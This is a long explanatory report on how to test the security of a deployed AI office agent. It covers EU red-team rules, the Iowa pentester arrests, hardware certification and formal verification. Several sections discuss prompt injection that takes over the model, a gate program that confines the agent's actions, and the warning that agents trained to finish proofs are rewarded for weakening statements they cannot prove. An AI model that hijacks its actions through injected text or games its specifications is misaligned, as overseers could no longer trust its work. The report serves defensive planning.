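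The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) determines which firms must be tested: the most important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the institutions that settle trades and record who owns securities. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks do not justify a test. Covered firms must run one at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) for the large banks it supervises, although the ECB can change the interval.

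Those large banks must hire outside testers for every test. Under DORA's text on EUR-Lex, other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must hire outside testers for every third test. All of them must use an outside company to research likely attackers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that internal testers already know what the firm's alarms can detect, while a real attacker would have to find out. The framework is a detailed guide to running the tests. It is not legally binding, but any organisation can use it, including the company with the office agent.

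Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because the staff who defend the network would be more alert if they knew. The table gives the main stages and the time allowed for each.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The firm sets the scope and hires the testers |
| Research on attackers | About 4 weeks | The researchers propose attacks, and the control team picks at least three |
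| Test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | The testers list permitted and forbidden methods, with ethical limits on deceiving staff |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The testers attack live systems and report every week |
| Reports and replay | Up to 10 weeks | Testers and defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together |
| Repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports | The firm explains the cause of each weakness and who will fix it |

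If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. The ECB reasons that real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore legal and moral limits. A leg-up lets the testers examine what would happen after a break-in they had no time to achieve. The final report must list every leg-up so that nobody mistakes a partly assisted attack for an independent one.

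The control team's leader can suspend the test if it endangers data or essential services. The ECB also wants contracts to prohibit testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. A criminal could use these methods, so a bank that kept its testers out could still be vulnerable to a bribe. The tests do not end in a pass or a fail.

Neither the Commission's regulation nor DORA's articles on these tests mention AI testers. The regulation requires an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The team must also supply references from at least five earlier assignments and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. These requirements prevent an AI agent from replacing the team, but they don't prohibit the team from using one.

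Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, comes closest to addressing the question. Her letter to the heads of large banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), accepts AI tools for finding weaknesses if the bank first assesses the risks and keeps people in charge of the tools. That passage concerns routine scanning rather than threat-led tests. Banks may also struggle to get the best tools. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that DORA does not guarantee Europe access to another party's AI for attacking systems.

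### The arrest of two testers in Iowa

Testers can be arrested even when they have written permission. In September 2019, police arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn at the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa. Both worked for the security company Coalfire, which the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired to test security at the state's courts. The rules of engagement allowed lockpicking as long as it caused no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

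De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, describe finding a courthouse door unlocked late at night. They closed it, got through it again to document the weakness, and set off an alarm, then waited for the police. Six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go, but the county sheriff arrived soon afterwards and had them taken to jail.

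They spent about 20 hours there on burglary charges, with bail set at $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespassing, and the following January Coalfire announced that the charges had been dismissed, in *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). The men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. They settled for $600,000 in January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, according to their lawyer's statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

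The account of that night comes from the men who sued, and no jury ruled on it because the case was settled. But there is independent evidence that the agreement was unclear. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch saying the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that an independent investigation found "disagreements and confusion" about the contracts.

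It was also unclear who could give permission, because the client was part of the state government while the courthouse belonged to the county. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts, and says the client had kept the test secret from law enforcement so that the results would be realistic. At another building, a state trooper had checked the same testers' authorisation and let them continue, so the outcome depended partly on which officer responded.

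Written authority for a physical test should therefore:

- name each building, the permitted hours, and the permitted methods, including whether testers may force or bypass a lock
- carry the signature of everyone who controls the site, such as the landlord as well as the tenant
- give the number of somebody senior who will answer at night and confirm the test
- set out what the client will do if the police detain a tester

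Under the ECB's framework, the control team should plan for the third and fourth of these problems by deciding in advance how to stop an alarm from becoming a police matter. The company could also tell one senior police officer about the test without telling its own staff.

The arrests affected later tests too. Iowa's chief justice issued new guidelines for testing the courts' security. De Mercurio and Wynn, who now work together at a security company, argue that the state's restrictions rule out much of the testing that exposed the courthouses' weaknesses.

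A person who starts an AI agent can be jailed for unauthorized testing it carries out, so they need written authority as clear as a human tester's.

### Testing hardware in a laboratory

Some hardware makers pay independent laboratories to attack their products, usually to obtain a certificate that customers or governments require. Two schemes are particularly common. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating almost any kind of security product, including the chips in bank cards and passports. FIPS 140-3 is a standard that the United States and Canada use for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data.

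To get a Common Criteria certificate, a product's maker first describes what the product should protect, against whom, and under what conditions. An approved laboratory then checks the design and documents and tries to break the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. The assurance levels, from 1 to 7, measure how thorough the evaluation was and do not directly measure how secure the product is.

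The laboratory also scores how hard each successful attack is. In the general method, evaluators add points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attack needs. A product passes the most demanding vulnerability analysis only if every practical attack scores at least 25. The table shows the scores for an imaginary attack, with and without an AI model that is assumed to halve the time and let a less skilled person carry it out.

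| Factor | Without AI | Points | With AI | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 7 | One month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents | 3 | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult | 4 | Moderately difficult | 4 |
| Equipment | Custom-made | 7 | Custom-made | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | | 21 |

The same chip would now fail. Better AI could therefore make an old certificate less meaningful even if nobody discovers a new kind of attack. Equipment and access still account for 11 of the 21 points, though, and a model does little to reduce those 11.

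FIPS 140-3 works more like a checklist. Laboratories confirm that the module uses approved algorithms correctly and meets the requirements of one of four levels. The lowest level requires little physical protection, while higher ones require the module to show signs of tampering or to erase its keys when somebody opens it. The certificate applies to particular versions of the module, so a maker that changes the firmware may need a new validation. Makers have often waited more than a year for one, and some have had to choose between selling the certified version and a repaired version that wasn't yet certified.

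Expert laboratories also miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. He measured its electromagnetic emissions and found that the duration of one step in creating a signature depended on a secret number. The flaw was in a software library from the chip's maker, Infineon. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels, even though the evaluators had physical access, good instruments and years of experience. A certificate, like a passed leakage test, is therefore evidence only about the attacks that the testers tried.

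The company with the office agent cannot send its rented server to a laboratory. It could ask the provider to keep the agent's keys in a certified module and check that the certificate covers the installed version, but the certificate would not cover the login tokens once the agent loaded them into the server's ordinary memory.

### Limits of human testing

Human red teams are expensive. At the university study's rate of $60 an hour, the smallest team the European rules allow would cost $86,400 if all three members worked full time for the 12 weeks of attack. Preparation, research on attackers and the bank's own staff would add to the cost, and experienced red teams probably charge more than $60 an hour. The ECB cites cost and resources as its reason for not expecting the tests more often than about every three years.

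Testers attack a bank that follows this timetable for 12 weeks out of 156, or about 8 per cent of the time. A port that an administrator opens the week after a test ends could stay open for nearly three years before the next red team arrives. Other tests should catch some of these changes. The Austrian regulator FMA's guidance, *DORA*, lists further testing after large changes, incidents or upgrades, and at least yearly testing of critical systems.

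The results also arrive slowly. Even with the shortest possible attack phase, a firm that used all the time allowed for the other stages would submit its repair plan about 14 months after the authority first notified it. The ECB lets the control team fix a critical weakness during the test, though, which avoids the worst delays.

Each test covers only a few of the ways into a firm, and the results depend heavily on who carries it out. In the university trial, different professionals found different weaknesses. Suppose any one team has a 20 per cent chance of finding a given weakness. If teams succeed or fail independently, two of them have a 36 per cent chance of finding it, and it would take 11 to reach 90 per cent. Few companies could afford 11 teams, but running an AI agent 11 times is cheap. Repeated runs of one model probably share more blind spots than separate human teams do, so they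 would find less than this calculation suggests.

People can't keep up with what AI finds, either. In May 2026, 21,119 candidate flaws from Mythos Preview still awaited outside review. At an hour each, as in the Python experiment, one person would need nearly 12 years to check them. Buch's letter asks banks to prepare for larger and more frequent batches of patches, and to have enough staff to install them.

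### Whether people should have the final say

Baird argues that AI-only security reviews can take hours instead of weeks and cost a tenth or a hundredth as much, and may be good enough for low-risk software. Where one missed flaw can cause a large financial loss, he wants experts to direct the AI, check its findings and judge their severity. He reasons that attackers combine people with AI, so a defence that uses AI alone is weaker. Ajayi similarly treats the output of automated scanners as provisional until a person confirms it.

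Sigma Prime sells expert reviews, so it benefits if customers accept Baird's argument. Part of that argument is also out of date. He considers attacks with many stages a weakness of AI, but models have since chained flaws to escape browsers and taken over AISI's hardest simulated network. His arguments about unstated intent hold up better.

The opposing view is that human inspection is becoming the weaker check. Maintainers and auditors had reviewed the EDK II network code for years before AI models found its 18-year-old flaw. In the experiment on approval screens, people accepted 24 per cent of harmful requests even with the best screen. On this view, a second machine check that does not rely on opinion, such as repeating an attack on a clean computer, is more useful to a company than a tired expert who has already read many reports. These examples do not show that AI is better at every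 kind of review, and no study cited here compares expert and AI judges on the same set of security findings.

Baird's strongest argument for combining people and AI is that only one of them has to find a flaw, which is true when they search separately. Suppose an AI finds 90 per cent of the flaws and a person, searching independently, finds half. Together they find 95 per cent. If the person instead has to approve each of the AI's findings and wrongly rejects one real flaw in ten, only 81 per cent of all the flaws are reported. The approval step still saves work by removing false reports, but it makes the search less complete.

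The usefulness of human judgement depends on the question. Running an attack against a fake token on a test machine can be a more reliable way to find out whether it steals the office agent's token than asking a reviewer. Whether ten orders of $900 should need approval is the company's decision. Expert opinion is most useful for questions between these two, such as how likely an attacker is to get the access that an attack requires. For those questions, a company could have an expert review the findings the AI rejected as well as those it accepted, since a wrongly rejected flaw would otherwise go unnoticed.

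## What formal verification can and cannot guarantee

A laboratory that certifies a chip or a red team that attacks a bank can report only on the attacks it tried. Formal verification can cover every possible input because it reasons about a program mathematically instead of running it. But the guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of the program and to the property someone chose to prove.

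### A function that never reads past its buffer

Suppose the office agent's email reader contains a function that returns four bytes from a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory n bytes long. The caller gives the starting position, i, counting from 0. The function returns the bytes only if i + 4 ≤ n. A proof that it never reads past the buffer has three parts:

- The model describes mathematically what each step of the function does.
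- The property is that every position the function reads lies between 0 and n − 1.
- The assumptions are that the buffer really is n bytes long and that nothing frees it during the read.

The function reads positions i to i + 3, and only when i + 4 ≤ n. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives i + 3 ≤ n − 1, which proves that the last position read is inside the buffer.

Suppose a function checks that i + 4 ≤ n before reading four bytes at position i of an n-byte buffer. This check is correct if the model uses ordinary whole numbers. But many programs store positions as 32-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 4,294,967,295. If an attacker asks for position 4,294,967,294, adding 4 gives 2, so the check passes and the function reads far outside the buffer. If the model used 32-bit arithmetic, the proof would fail, revealing the bug to the developer. Checking that n ≥ 4 and then that i ≤ n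 − 4 avoids the problem, because n − 4 can't wrap round when n is at least 4.

The property can also be too weak. A function that rejects every request never reads past the end of the buffer, so it satisfies the property but is useless. And if a caller passes the wrong value of n, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

A proof checker confirms each step of a proof, but other software that the proof relies on can have bugs, as the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler did. On the blog kirancodes, a researcher describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The proof relied on the assumption that Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a Lean program needs to run, was correct. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in that runtime.

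### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For a long time, such proofs took too much work for nearly everyone. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating system core. Its developers proved that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about two lines of C per person per working day. The original proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written machine code and the hardware worked correctly.

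In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library to see whether the library crashes or fails an assertion, a check the developers wrote into the code. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a claim about all inputs, and Claude wrote the proof.

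Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The core of Rocq, an established proof checker, verified every proof. The work took a few weeks.

Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take 38 billion years.

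OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

These proofs have several limits:

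- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, but most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm.
- Each program runs as a single thread, so the proofs do not cover race conditions between threads.
- Each program includes its libraries in one file, while most real programs load them separately when they start.
- The processor behaves exactly as the model describes, so a bit flipped by Rowhammer is outside the proof.
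- Some libraries needed fixes first, so a company that still runs the old version does not get the guarantee.

A library proven never to crash could still return the wrong answer for every input. Claude proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published zlib specification.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an x86 program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Such a proof is difficult partly because glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems, selects heavily optimised code to suit the processor. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the modelled chip, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the simpler library that Anthropic used.

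The x86 proof assumes one specific processor model, a single thread, and an operating system that never refuses the program's requests for memory. It also does not rule out a crash during start-up. The project began only in mid-September 2026, and Leip calls the release a research preview, so these restrictions may not last long.

Proofs can also account for some hardware faults. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) built a framework that models a 32-bit RISC-V processor in which faults can occur while a program runs. A developer can then try to prove that the program still behaves correctly when they do. Such proofs are harder because the program can execute in many more ways, and they cover only the kinds of fault that the developer describes.

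### Proving that a program's timing reveals nothing

A proof that a program never crashes does not prevent it from leaking a secret through its timing. That requires a different property. Let the trace of a run be the list of everything an attacker might observe, such as which addresses the program reads and which way it branches. A program P is constant-time if, for every public input p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂:

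trace(P, p, s₁) = trace(P, p, s₂)

Suppose a program compares a caller's guess with a secret four-digit code. The guess is the public input, because an attacker may have chosen it. One version of the program compares one digit at a time and stops at the first difference. The other always compares all four and combines the results with arithmetic, without branching. The table shows what each version does when the guess is 7300.

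| Version | Trace if the secret is 7319 | Trace if the secret is 5319 | Constant-time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first difference | Reads digits 1, 2 and 3 | Reads digit 1 | No |
| Always compares all four | Reads digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Reads digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes |

Two runs are enough to show that the first version fails. An attacker can use the leak to work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

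The proof that the second version passes relies on the program's structure, because two matching runs cover only one of nearly 50 million pairs of four-digit codes. There are far more pairs of login tokens. The loop always runs four times, each address depends only on the loop's counter, and no branch depends on a secret digit. The caller still learns whether the guess was right, but that is the program's purpose, and the answer is not part of the trace.

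Tools can automate this reasoning. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes one called CT-Verif. It combines two copies of a program that have the same public input but may have different secrets, then uses a solver to check whether their traces can differ.

### Leakage contracts

The information that belongs in the trace depends on the processor. In 2021 Guarnieri and colleagues proposed specifying it with hardware-software contracts, now usually called leakage contracts, which state what each kind of instruction may reveal. For example, a contract can account for leaks through the cache by including the address of every memory access in the trace, as *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) explains.

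A contract divides the work into two proofs. The software developer, who doesn't need to know how the chip works inside, proves that runs with equal public inputs have equal contract traces. The chip designer proves that if two runs start with the processor's internal components in the same state and have equal contract traces, an attacker measuring the chip sees no difference between them. Together, the proofs show that the attacker cannot learn the secret from those measurements.

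Reineke illustrates this with a simple chip that takes one cycle for a division if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. The table compares three contracts for the chip.

| What the contract lets division reveal | Does the chip obey it? | Can a program that divides by a secret pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The divisor | Yes | No |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes, if the secret is never 0 or 1 |
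| The number being divided, but not the divisor | No | Yes, for any secret |

The first contract is safe but stricter than necessary, because it rejects some programs that would not leak on this chip. The third is dangerous because a developer could write a valid proof under it that a program divides by a secret without leaking it. On the real chip, the division would take one cycle if the secret were 0 and 32 cycles if it were 42, so the program's timing would leak information about the secret.

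Spectre exposed the same kind of omission on a much larger scale. The rules of constant-time programming rely on assumptions that do not hold on modern processors, which also run instructions speculatively. The old proofs remained mathematically valid, but they no longer showed that the programs were safe on those processors.

Researchers have since written contracts that include speculative execution. But existing analysis tools have their contracts built in, so someone has to change the tools when a new leak appears. A proof that assumed the predictor stayed clean would not rule out Interrupt Injection, the 2026 attack that corrupts the predictor after the kernel has cleaned it.

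### Which processors anyone has checked

The proofs about chips have so far covered fairly simple, open-source designs. Reineke reports that the tool LeaVe verified three RISC-V processors, including Ibex, a small core for embedded devices. A separate project proved Ibex secure against attackers who measure its power use, under a contract written for that purpose. Another tool verified a simple processor that runs instructions out of order.

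Writing the contract is hard too, because it takes detailed knowledge of the chip. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) presents LeaSyn, which builds contracts automatically and produced them for six processors. It tests the design to see what leaks, proposes a contract, and then tries to prove that the contract covers every leak. A person still has to supply a template of possible leaks, and the contract will be imprecise if the template describes the real leaks badly.

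Tools that handle larger designs are more limited in other ways. VeloCT works on BOOM, a much more complex RISC-V processor, but can only list the instructions that are safe to use with secrets. Its list excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data.

Outside researchers cannot inspect the designs of commercial x86 and Arm processors like the one in the office agent's server. Reineke thinks such processors are probably too complex even for their makers to verify with current methods. Intel and Arm offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. These guarantees do not rule out leaks through speculation, and nobody has yet turned them into a complete contract.

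Researchers therefore test commercial chips instead. A program called Revizor generates pairs of inputs that should look identical under a contract, runs them on the chip, and reports any difference. It has found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. So the company could have a proof that the agent's token-handling code obeys a contract, but only test evidence that the server does.

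### Networks and protocols

Formal verification can also prove that no permitted route connects two machines. Routers and firewalls compare each packet's header with a list of rules to decide whether to forward it. A verification tool translates these rules into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any packet could travel from, say, the monitoring machine to the token store. A header with two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol number has about 2 × 10³¹ possible values, far too many to test one by one, so the solver rules them out in large groups. Amazon's cloud service has offered customers such tools for years.

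The person who states the property has to consider what an attacker can do. In the office agent's network, a tool could prove that no packet can travel directly from the former contractor's home to the token store, but the attack through the monitoring machine would still work. To be useful, the property has to cover chains of connections and logins, so the tool needs data on the company's accounts as well as its network routes.

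A proof that two parts of a network are separate assumes that each device obeys its rules, that the verification tool has the rules currently in force, and that no unlisted cable or laptop connects the two parts. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a mistake in a router's settings let the models skip the first stage of the attack. Verification could have caught the mistake if it used the router's actual settings, but not if it used the designers' plan.

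Researchers have also verified the protocols that machines use to communicate. The main example is TLS 1.3, which encrypts most web traffic. Several teams analysed its drafts with automated provers before it became a standard in 2018. In their models, the attacker can read, block, change and replay every message. The central property is that when a client finishes connecting to a genuine server, nobody else knows the key that encrypts their conversation.

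The proofs assume that the cryptographic algorithms are sound and that private keys stay private. An attacker who extracted a server's key by measuring power consumption could impersonate the server even though the protocol was working as proved. The models used in these proofs also usually leave out message length, which is why the Whisper Leak attack could identify the topic of conversations that TLS had encrypted correctly.

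Assumptions about keys can be hard to notice. TLS 1.3 lets two machines identify each other with a key they already share. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that if a machine uses the same shared key both as a client and as a server, an attacker can send the machine's own messages back to it, and it will accept itself as its partner. Existing proofs missed this attack because they in effect assumed that each machine used a shared key in only one role.

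### Payments that need two people

Suppose the company decides that no single employee may release funds. Its payment system can create, edit, approve and release a payment. The property to prove is that the system never releases a payment unless two different accounts have approved it. The proof shows that this is true at the start, when the system has released nothing, and that none of the four actions can make it false.

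Mistakes are likely in the "edit" action. If somebody can change the supplier's bank account after the second approval, the property above still holds, because two user accounts approved the payment. The company would want a stronger property, that both approvals apply to the payment's current details. The proof would fail until the developers made every edit cancel the earlier approvals.

The proof is about accounts, so it assumes that each one belongs to a different person. An administrator who can create a second account can still release money alone, and so can an attacker who has stolen two passwords.

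No proof can show that two employees will not be fooled, because nobody has a mathematical model that accurately predicts what people will believe. A second approver should still help. The best approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested had an error rate of 24.2 per cent. At that rate, two employees who erred independently would both approve about 5.9 per cent of harmful requests. They would do worse if they read the same misleading summary or if each relied on the other to check it.

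### Limits on the office agent

The same reasoning applies to the office agent. Its developers could put a small program, a gate, between the language model and the company's accounts. The model can only send requests to the gate, and the gate decides whether to carry them out. A proof could then establish that:

- no single payment above $1,000 leaves without an employee's approval
- the model never receives a login token, because the gate adds the token to each permitted request itself
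- no request from the model can change the gate's own rules

The proof treats the language model as a source of arbitrary requests, in any order, and shows that the properties hold for all of them. They therefore hold even if a prompt injection completely controls the model. The proof also applies to any model the company uses, so it does not have to be repeated after a model upgrade.

The guarantee depends on the gate being the only way to reach the accounts. If another machine can fetch tokens from the token store without a password, an attacker can bypass the gate. A bit flip in the server's memory could also raise the gate's limit, unless the proof covers such faults.

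The agent can still do harm within its limits, for example by paying a false invoice for $900 or sending a confidential summary to the wrong colleague. Nobody can yet prove that it will not, because researchers have no formal definition of a sensible purchase or a suspicious email, and they lack methods that work at the necessary scale. They have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, for instance that tiny changes to an image do not alter how the network classifies it, but a large language model has billions of weights and accepts any text.

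### Cheap proofs and the choice of property

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further, arguing that if AI lets verification scale, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability. Galois sells verification services, so it would benefit from this change.

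Progress has been fast. Galois' earlier post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to act as its project manager. At the rate of the seL4 project, 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. Machine-written proofs are probably much wordier, so the real saving is smaller, but still very large.

The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part of verification is now describing the system accurately and choosing what to prove. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a data store that uses a published method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude's model passed every check, but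 it was very close to the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

AI can also get the property wrong. In another experiment that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked an AI system to translate into formal mathematics the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. A proof about the office agent would also guarantee nothing if it covered only purchases by "registered agents" and the model of the system contained none.

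Errors in formal statements and specifications are common. One AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The software accepted 89.5 per cent of them, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. When researchers asked language models to judge AI-written program specifications, the models missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus warn that training an agent to complete proofs rewards it for weakening a statement that it cannot prove.

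Other practitioners have similar doubts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, believes that AI has already made verification mainstream, but says the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence in a system. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formal code can be as sloppy as any other. Symbolic Software, a security company, says in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that it found five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which promotes its code as verified. The two companies are in a public dispute, and Cryspen has published a reply about what verification can and cannot do. A buyer of such a library should at least ask which functions the proofs cover and what the proofs assume.

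Anthropic and Theorem reduced these risks by working directly on compiled code, so no AI model had to paraphrase the program, and by taking the properties to check from tests that people had already written. Using existing tests works well for crashes, but few companies have a ready-made test for what their purchasing rules mean.

Testing can check a formal model against the real system. In a related project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both it and the standard interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences came from known edge cases.

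Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, first verified a model of the rules for account balances. It started while the design was still only a document, so it could catch mistakes before anyone wrote the code. It later proved that the C++ function that checks these rules was equivalent to the model.

Formal verification can't determine what the company wants. The office agent's $1,000 limit could apply to each order or to each supplier's daily total. A developer could write a flawless proof for either reading, but only the daily limit would stop the split orders. A language model can help by describing the split orders to the finance director in plain words and asking whether the payments should go through. It can then turn the answer into a formal property and write the proof.

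## Dividing the work for a deployed agent

A company that deploys an AI agent needs to check it with several methods, because proofs, code reviews and red teams each reveal weaknesses that the others cannot. For the office agent, the company can divide the work by type of weakness and then limit the damage from any weaknesses that everyone misses.

### A plan for the office agent

In this plan, the gate is the small program that stands between the agent's language model and the company's accounts.

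| Weakness | The AI's part | The human's part | What a proof can cover | Evidence to keep | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Review the repository, build attacks in a sandbox, repeat them on a clean copy | Judge severity and approve fixes | The email reader never reads outside its buffer | Versions of the code, compiler and model, number of runs, working demonstrations | A change to the code, compiler or libraries, or a much stronger model |
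| Unstated rules | Find cases that the purchasing policy leaves open, such as split orders | Decide what the rule is | The payment system obeys the rule as written | The rule, its date and the name of the person who set it | A change to the policy or to who may spend |
| Processor timing | Compare the processor and firmware with known flaws, run known attacks on a matching machine | Get the provider's permission and rent the machine | The token-handling code obeys a leakage contract | Processor model, firmware version, and a result showing that the attack works on a vulnerable machine | A new processor, new firmware or a newly published attack |
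| Physical access | Look for gaps in certificates and supply records | Inspect the site or obtain the provider's test results | The code withstands the kinds of fault in the model | Certificates, the versions they cover, and a list of who can enter | A new provider, site or type of hardware |
| Live network | Scan and attack with fake tokens inside an enforced scope | Authorise the test and watch it | No listed chain of routes and logins leads from outside to the token store | The settings on the day, the approved scope and the attack log | A new machine, route or account, and otherwise every month |
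| Staff | Draft messages and analyse the results | Approve the deception and explain it to staff afterwards | No payment leaves until two accounts have approved it | The messages, the number of people tested and the number who complied | A new approver, approval screen or type of fraud |
| Prompt injection | Send adaptive attacks to test copies | Choose the actions that must never depend on the model | The gate refuses forbidden requests, whatever the model sends | Model version, instructions, tools, attempts and successes | A change to the model, its instructions or its tools |

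The company should settle the purchasing rules first, since Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many logic bugs in code review once researchers had stated the rule. Code review and prompt-injection tests can start right after that because they run on copies. Tests of the live network and the staff need permission and take up people's time, so they should wait until the company has made the easy fixes. Otherwise, it may pay a red team to find an open port that a scan would have found in minutes.

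Ajayi treats hardware and physical testing as out of scope unless the client arranges separate written authorisation, safety planning and the equipment owner's approval. A company that buys a standard audit therefore probably won't get these tests unless it asks for them.

The evidence should let another tester repeat the work. For prompt injection, Ajayi also asks testers to compare each attack with harmless input. If the office agent attaches its token to a reply after a hostile email, the tester should check whether it does the same after an ordinary one. If it does, the fault is in how the agent writes replies, and a filter for hostile text would not fix it.

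The provider of a hosted model can change the model or its filters without the company knowing, even if the company's own code stays the same. Ajayi therefore limits each result to the versions and times on record. For the same reason, the plan needs fixed retest dates as well as events that trigger a retest.

Estimating how long a mistake would go unnoticed helps to choose those dates. Suppose someone opens a port by mistake at a random time, and each network test has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. On average, the port stays open for half an interval before the next test and another full interval because some tests miss it. That is about six and a half weeks with monthly tests and 18 months with yearly tests.

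### How many weaknesses remain

A company can compare plans by estimating how many weaknesses each one would leave:

expected weaknesses left = Σ nᵢ(1 − sᵢdᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of weaknesses in class i, sᵢ is the share of them within the scope of the tests, and dᵢ is the share of those in scope that the tests detect. The symbol Σ means the sum over all classes. The formula assumes that the company fixes every weakness the tests detect.

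In this invented example, an office agent has ten weaknesses: six in its code, two in the network, one in the hardware and one among the staff.

| Class | Weaknesses at the start | Left after a code review that catches 90% | Left after a code review that catches 99% | Left after the 90% review and a network test that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
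| Hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4.6 | 4.06 | 3.6 |

Raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent would be a great technical achievement and would cut the missed code flaws to a tenth. But it would reduce the total number of weaknesses by only 0.54, while a mediocre network test reduces it by one. Even a perfect code review would leave four weaknesses, because s is zero for the other three classes.

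The network test could catch half of the weaknesses by covering the whole network and missing half of what is there (s = 1, d = 0.5), or by covering half the network and finding everything in it (s = 0.5, d = 1). A better model would help only in the first case, because in the second somebody has to give permission to test the rest of the network.

A real company doesn't know these numbers, but it can estimate d by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. Ten planted weaknesses give only a rough estimate. If the testers find seven, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

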